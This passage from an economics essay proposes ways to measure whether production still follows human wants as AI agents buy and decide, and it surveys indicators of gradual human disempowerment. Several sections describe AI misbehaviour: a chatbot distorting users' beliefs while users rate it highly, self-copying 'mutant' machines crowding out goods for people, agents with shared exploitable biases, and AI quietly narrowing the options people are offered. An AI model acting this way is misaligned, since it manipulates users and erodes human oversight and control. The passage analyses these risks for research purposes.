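Land, energy and chips need separate records because the input-output tables do not distinguish AI operators from other businesses. The tables show how much electricity households and each industry bought, but one industry's purchases can cover both data centers and ordinary offices.

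### A test that researchers could repeat

The most direct way to measure the response per unit wanted is to wait for something to change people's tastes and see what producers do. The cause must come from outside the market, like a medical finding that no producer paid for. Researchers should also decide in advance how they will choose events. Otherwise they may notice mainly the changes in taste that producers responded to, because those show up in shops.

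A standing panel of shoppers could measure how much tastes changed by making real purchases at fixed prices every month. Half, chosen at random, would shop from a plain list, while the other half would see the usual ads, rankings and recommendations. Purchases by the first half would give an estimate of T, the change in taste before sellers respond, and purchases by the second half would give an estimate of D, the shift that remains after they respond.

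Suppose that after the finding about fiber, the plain-list group buys 10 percent more rye bread and the other group 8 percent more. Sellers have canceled a fifth of the change, so w is 0.2. A year later, bakers are making 4.8 percent more rye than they otherwise would have, so k is 4.8 / 8, or 0.6. The response per unit wanted is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Dividing 4.8 by 10 gives the same answer, so researchers need D only to tell whether sellers or producers caused a change in the response.

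Researchers need a comparison good to estimate what bakers would otherwise have made. White bread would be a bad choice because its output falls when people switch to rye. Dog biscuits might work better because they also use grain but are rarely a substitute for rye.

Members of the panel's plain-list group still see advertising at home, and if it has already changed their minds, researchers will underestimate both T and w. Testing them soon after the news would help, but people's tastes may take months to settle.

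Each round should cover the same types of goods and the same waiting times, perhaps three months, one year and three years. It should include both rises and falls in taste, because sellers may accept a new fashion but resist the loss of an old one. Researchers should record when a popular AI agent switches to a new model. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and his colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same products very different market shares. An update could therefore shift sales of rye across the country without any change in people's tastes.

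### False alarms

An investment boom lowers the human demand share even if people are buying as much as before. In the two-industry economy used earlier to explain input-output analysis, 39 percent of computing output served households. If firms double their investment in computing for a year, that share drops to about 25 percent, although households consume the same amount. The drop is a false alarm if the new computers later answer people's questions or plan bakeries' deliveries.

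The third quarter of 2025 could have caused a false alarm. Investment in data centers reached a record (Treasury & Risk, 2026), and research and information processing equipment led the growth in investment (BEA, 2026). But consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.5 percent, and Axios' *GDP report is a much-needed vote of confidence for the economy* (2025) credited it, rather than AI investment, with most of that quarter's growth.

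One remedy is to spread the cost of equipment over the years firms use it, and to attribute each year's share to whoever buys the output. A data center that serves people for five years then counts toward the human demand share in all five. This makes the figures less volatile, but someone must guess in the first year whom the computers will later serve.

Sometimes the investment never produces anything for people to consume. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. A few "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than the rest. If nobody can reliably tell them apart from normal machines, they spread until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. This result applies to a simplified economy and is not a forecast.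 But in the early years of such an economy, the human demand share would fall as it does in an ordinary boom, so a decline that lasts longer than the equipment does should count as a real warning.

Temporary bottlenecks cause false alarms about k. Because pork takes most of a year to respond to demand, a test after three months would find almost no response even in a healthy market. A shortage of chips or transformers could similarly delay the response in electronics or electricity. Comparing only results measured after equal waiting times removes part of the problem. A low response after three months could prompt a closer look. A low response after three years would be much stronger evidence, but the warning would come much later.

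The figures can also make the effect of AI agents look worse than it is. If households let agents do all their shopping, the share of purchases that AI systems choose rises to 100 percent, but production can still follow people's tastes. Hadfield and Koh give two conditions under which prices would still reflect what people want despite agents' mistakes. Each buyer must be too small to affect the price, and the mistakes must be independent of each other and average zero. If one agent mistakenly buys white bread instead of rye and another makes the opposite mistake, total sales of each bread stay the same.

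The second condition is the doubtful one, because many people may use the same model. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) argues that agents' biases are uniform and consistent, and that they can be exploited without anyone planning it. If a store sells its top positions to the highest bidders and agents favor whatever is at the top, those bidders get the sales, even if the store doesn't understand why. Agents would then raise w, and the alarm would be justified.

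An agent that departs from its user's wishes may still do her some good. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which distortions in what agents buy lead to lower prices, and consumers can gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the agents' mistakes. Suppose agents refuse to pay more than $4.20 for a loaf of rye when their users would have paid $4.40. Some users go without rye, and bakers respond less to a rise in demand, so k falls. But if a single bakery dominates the town, the refusals may force it to charge everyone less. People could then be better off even though k is lower.

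### Missed cases

The test starts from people's tastes on the day of the news, so it misses anything that shaped those tastes earlier. If years of conversations with chatbots have led people to want what is easiest for AI companies to supply, producers may respond to every later change in taste and the measures will look excellent.

Researchers can look for this kind of influence in users' conversations with chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but these became more common over time, and users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly. The study also looked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief or acted on it. Among conversations that users had rated, signs of distorted beliefs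 rose markedly from June 2025.

People who rate a conversation may be unusual, and the mix of users may have changed, so the rise is only suggestive. The high ratings are perhaps more important here, because a chatbot that people like while it distorts their judgment would pass any test based on what they choose to use.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index that covers a wider area, the influence of people on culture. It has four parts:

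- how much cultural production comes from people rather than AI
- how many decisions about what to show audiences have meaningful human oversight
- how much of their social time people spend with each other rather than with AI
- whether AI-made culture is as varied as the human culture it joins

The last part uses entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Griffiths and colleagues used for causal specificity. This part equals 1 when AI output is at least as varied as human output and falls toward 0 as AI output becomes more uniform. An elasticity could not detect this narrowing, because it measures how producers respond to what people already want. If every story and song a teenager encounters comes in one of three styles, she may never want a fourth, so the elasticity would not register its absence. But the index depends on disputable definitions. It counts oversight as meaningful only if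 people overrule the algorithm often enough, so an editor who rarely overrules it because its recommendations are good would fail the test.

Both measures also miss needs that people cannot pay to meet, as with the 20 people who could not afford bread. If a tenth of the town lost their incomes and stopped buying bread, its human demand share would stay at 1, and bakers might respond to the remaining customers as well as before. Because neither measure might fall, the amounts that the poorest households get should be reported alongside them.

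Producers may also respond to small changes in what people want while something prevents them from responding to large ones. Suppose a region's rules let the land used for housing grow by at most 2 percent and reserve the rest for data centers and farms. If people want 2 percent more land for homes and builders supply 1 percent more, k is 0.5. If people want 20 percent more, builders can supply at most 2 percent more, so k is at most 0.1. Most outside events change tastes only slightly, so years of testing might keep giving a k of 0.5 without revealing the limit.

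Large changes in taste are rare, so rather than wait for one, researchers could ask what would happen if one occurred. They would look up legal limits, spare capacity and the time it takes to build more, much as bank regulators ask how a bank would cope with a severe recession. The answers would be less certain than a measured response, but they would at least reveal a fixed limit like the one on housing land.

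A slow decline is hard to detect because the change each year is small compared with the error in measuring it. Suppose researchers test 25 changes in taste a year, an ambitious number, and the typical error in each result is 0.2. The error in the yearly average is 0.2 / √25, or 0.04, and the error in the difference between two yearly averages is about 0.057. If the response per unit wanted falls from 0.47 to 0.18 over 20 years, it drops by only about 0.015 a year, a quarter of that error, so each annual bulletin could truthfully report no significant change from the year before.

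Comparing every year with the first would help, because the total decline would reach twice the error after about eight years, when the response had fallen to about 0.35. That is early enough to act on, but *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that nobody may be paying attention. It describes a future in which governments rush to help industries that visibly collapse but do not respond as people's economic role shrinks a little every year. This is a scenario rather than evidence, but it is a good reason to decide beforehand how large a fall from the starting value should trigger action.

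### Counting AI systems instead of responses

Kulveit and colleagues propose a much broader set of indicators. For the economy, they would measure AI's share of output as a category separate from labor and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. They would also compare the wealth of AI-heavy industries with that of industries that rely on people. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of new laws, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them, and the part AI plays in courts, policymaking and the security services.

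These indicators can detect changes before they affect production. If AI systems take over most investment decisions but so far decide as the managers did, k and w will stay the same, while the fraction of decisions made by AI will rise sharply. This matters because people would then depend on the AI systems continuing to decide that way. The political indicators also cover decisions that people can't make through their own purchases, such as whether to build a flood wall.

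A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, objects that many proposed measures of disempowerment do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. Programmers who let AI write all their code may have lost control of their work, or they may be building things they could never have built alone, and the share of code that AI writes is the same in both cases.

The objection applies to much existing work. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and social life. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) gathers figures on AI investment, firms' adoption of AI, robots and computing's energy use, and describes its approach as "diagnostic rather than causal". Such figures show that AI is spreading, but not whether people have more or less influence as a result.

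Testing whether production responds to a change in people's tastes answers part of this objection. If a bakery lets AI place all its flour orders, the test shows whether the bakery still switches to rye when its customers do. But the human demand share has the same weakness as the adoption figures, because an AI operator's purchases may or may not ultimately serve people.

The post also suggests interviewing people about how they use AI, checking whether they can predict what a system will do, and testing whether people who approve AI decisions really examine them. For example, auditors might slip 20 bad orders into the 1,000 sent to a manager for approval each month. If she stops only two, her approval is mostly a formality. An elasticity would not reveal this as long as the AI's own orders happened to be good. A reply to the post adds that oversight can fail even when people spot the problem,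 because they fear liability or the organization reacts too slowly.

The post also mentions formal measures of power from computer science. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets four requirements for a measure of a person's control. The measure should not depend on assumptions about which goals are likely, should count steering rather than luck, should have a meaningful zero and one, and should support an index of how much control the person has lost. The paper finds that two well-known measures do not meet all four. One, called POWER, is the value a person can expect to achieve, averaged over many possible goals. It depends on an assumption about how likely each goal is, and it gives a high score to someone who receives large rewards whatever she does.

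The other, called empowerment, is the amount of information that a person's actions can carry into the future state of the world. It is closely related to causal specificity and avoids both faults. But it takes no account of what the person values, so a fall in empowerment doesn't show how much worse she can now do by her own standards. The forum post illustrates the problem with the example of someone who has a remote control for the universe. She is not very powerful if nobody has told her what the buttons do, even though each button has a huge effect.

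The response per unit wanted, k × (1 − w), meets some of these requirements. It doesn't count output that matches people's wants by luck, because output has to change when their wants do. A value of zero means that a change in taste has no effect on production. A value of one means that producers match the change exactly, although the value can exceed one when costs fall as an industry grows. The measure still involves assumptions, because it depends on which changes in taste researchers choose to test. Like empowerment, it also leaves out how much the change matters to people. A fall from 0.47 to 0.18 would do far more harm if the product were insulin than if it were scented candles.

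### Coalitions and forecasts

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organization RAND. They look for decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle a question if they agree. A coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

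Suppose a company board has five human members and decides by majority. Any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. If AI systems take over two of the seats, only one all-human coalition is left, and the other nine need at least one AI vote. If an AI system takes a third seat, the three AI members can outvote the two people. The minimal coalitions have three members throughout, so the change is visible in their composition but not in their size.

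Elasticities might not change at any of these stages, because production follows demand as before as long as the AI members vote for what customers want. Elasticities measure what producers do now, so they can't identify who could decide differently, as an analysis of coalitions can.

Moon and Boudreaux use "human disenfranchisement" for the replacement of people in such roles and "AI enfranchisement" for the arrival of AI systems with decision-making power. Their third mechanism is agenda control, in which people still make the decision but AI chooses their options. If an AI system picks three suppliers out of twenty and five people vote on the three, all ten three-person coalitions are human, but the system has ruled out seventeen suppliers before anyone votes. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms because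 people would not know about the missing options.

Shopping data have the same limitation, since purchases show only what people chose from the goods offered to them. A person could check for this by drawing up an independent list from time to time and seeing what the AI system left out. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decisions AI systems handle. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" that would assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

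The model's formal end state is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. A human dictator would also fit this description, so we also need to look at who belongs to the coalition. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations check whether they could restore human decision-making. Elasticities can't measure this. Two economies could both have a response per unit wanted of 0.18 even if people still know how to run the power plants in only one of them.

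Counting coalitions suits boards and legislatures better than markets. No group of shoppers votes on how much rye a town bakes, and a shopper who belongs to no decisive coalition still has some influence through what she buys. The two approaches are therefore better used together. One could count coalitions in the companies that control land, energy and chips, and measure responses in the markets they supply.

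Another proposal, the Gradual Disempowerment Index, was still at the planning stage in August 2025. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who worked on the paper with Kulveit, told the podcast of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours that others, including his coauthor Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, were "trying to make" it. Duvenaud thought the work would be very hard because it requires defining what it means for a group to want something, then saying what would have happened if the group had wanted something else. In July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes, on the spread of AI, readiness for artificial general intelligence and threats to American democracy, but none on disempowerment.

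A warning measure could work like the index described in Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, which combines forecasts on many specific questions, such as whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election. The index rises when forecasters think such events have become more likely. A disempowerment index built this way could warn of losses before they happen, whereas an elasticity describes a response that has already taken place. It could also include questions about courts, culture and war, where there are no prices. But it would measure what forecasters believe, and its level would depend heavily on which questions its designers chose.

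Elasticities partly resolve Duvenaud's difficulty. For a single good, one can define fairly exactly what it means for people to want more of it, then observe what producers do. Defining what a whole society wants from its laws or its culture is much harder, and neither has a demand curve.

Kulveit and colleagues also point out that we have no outside standard for checking how well most of these systems serve people. We could test a warning measure on periods when we already know whether consumers' preferences directed production. Under wartime rationing, for example, governments deliberately stopped shoppers' tastes from deciding what factories made, and later let them do so again. The seller offset would be hard to recover from old records, but k might not be. If a measure did not fall during rationing and recover afterward, we would have little reason to trust it with AI.
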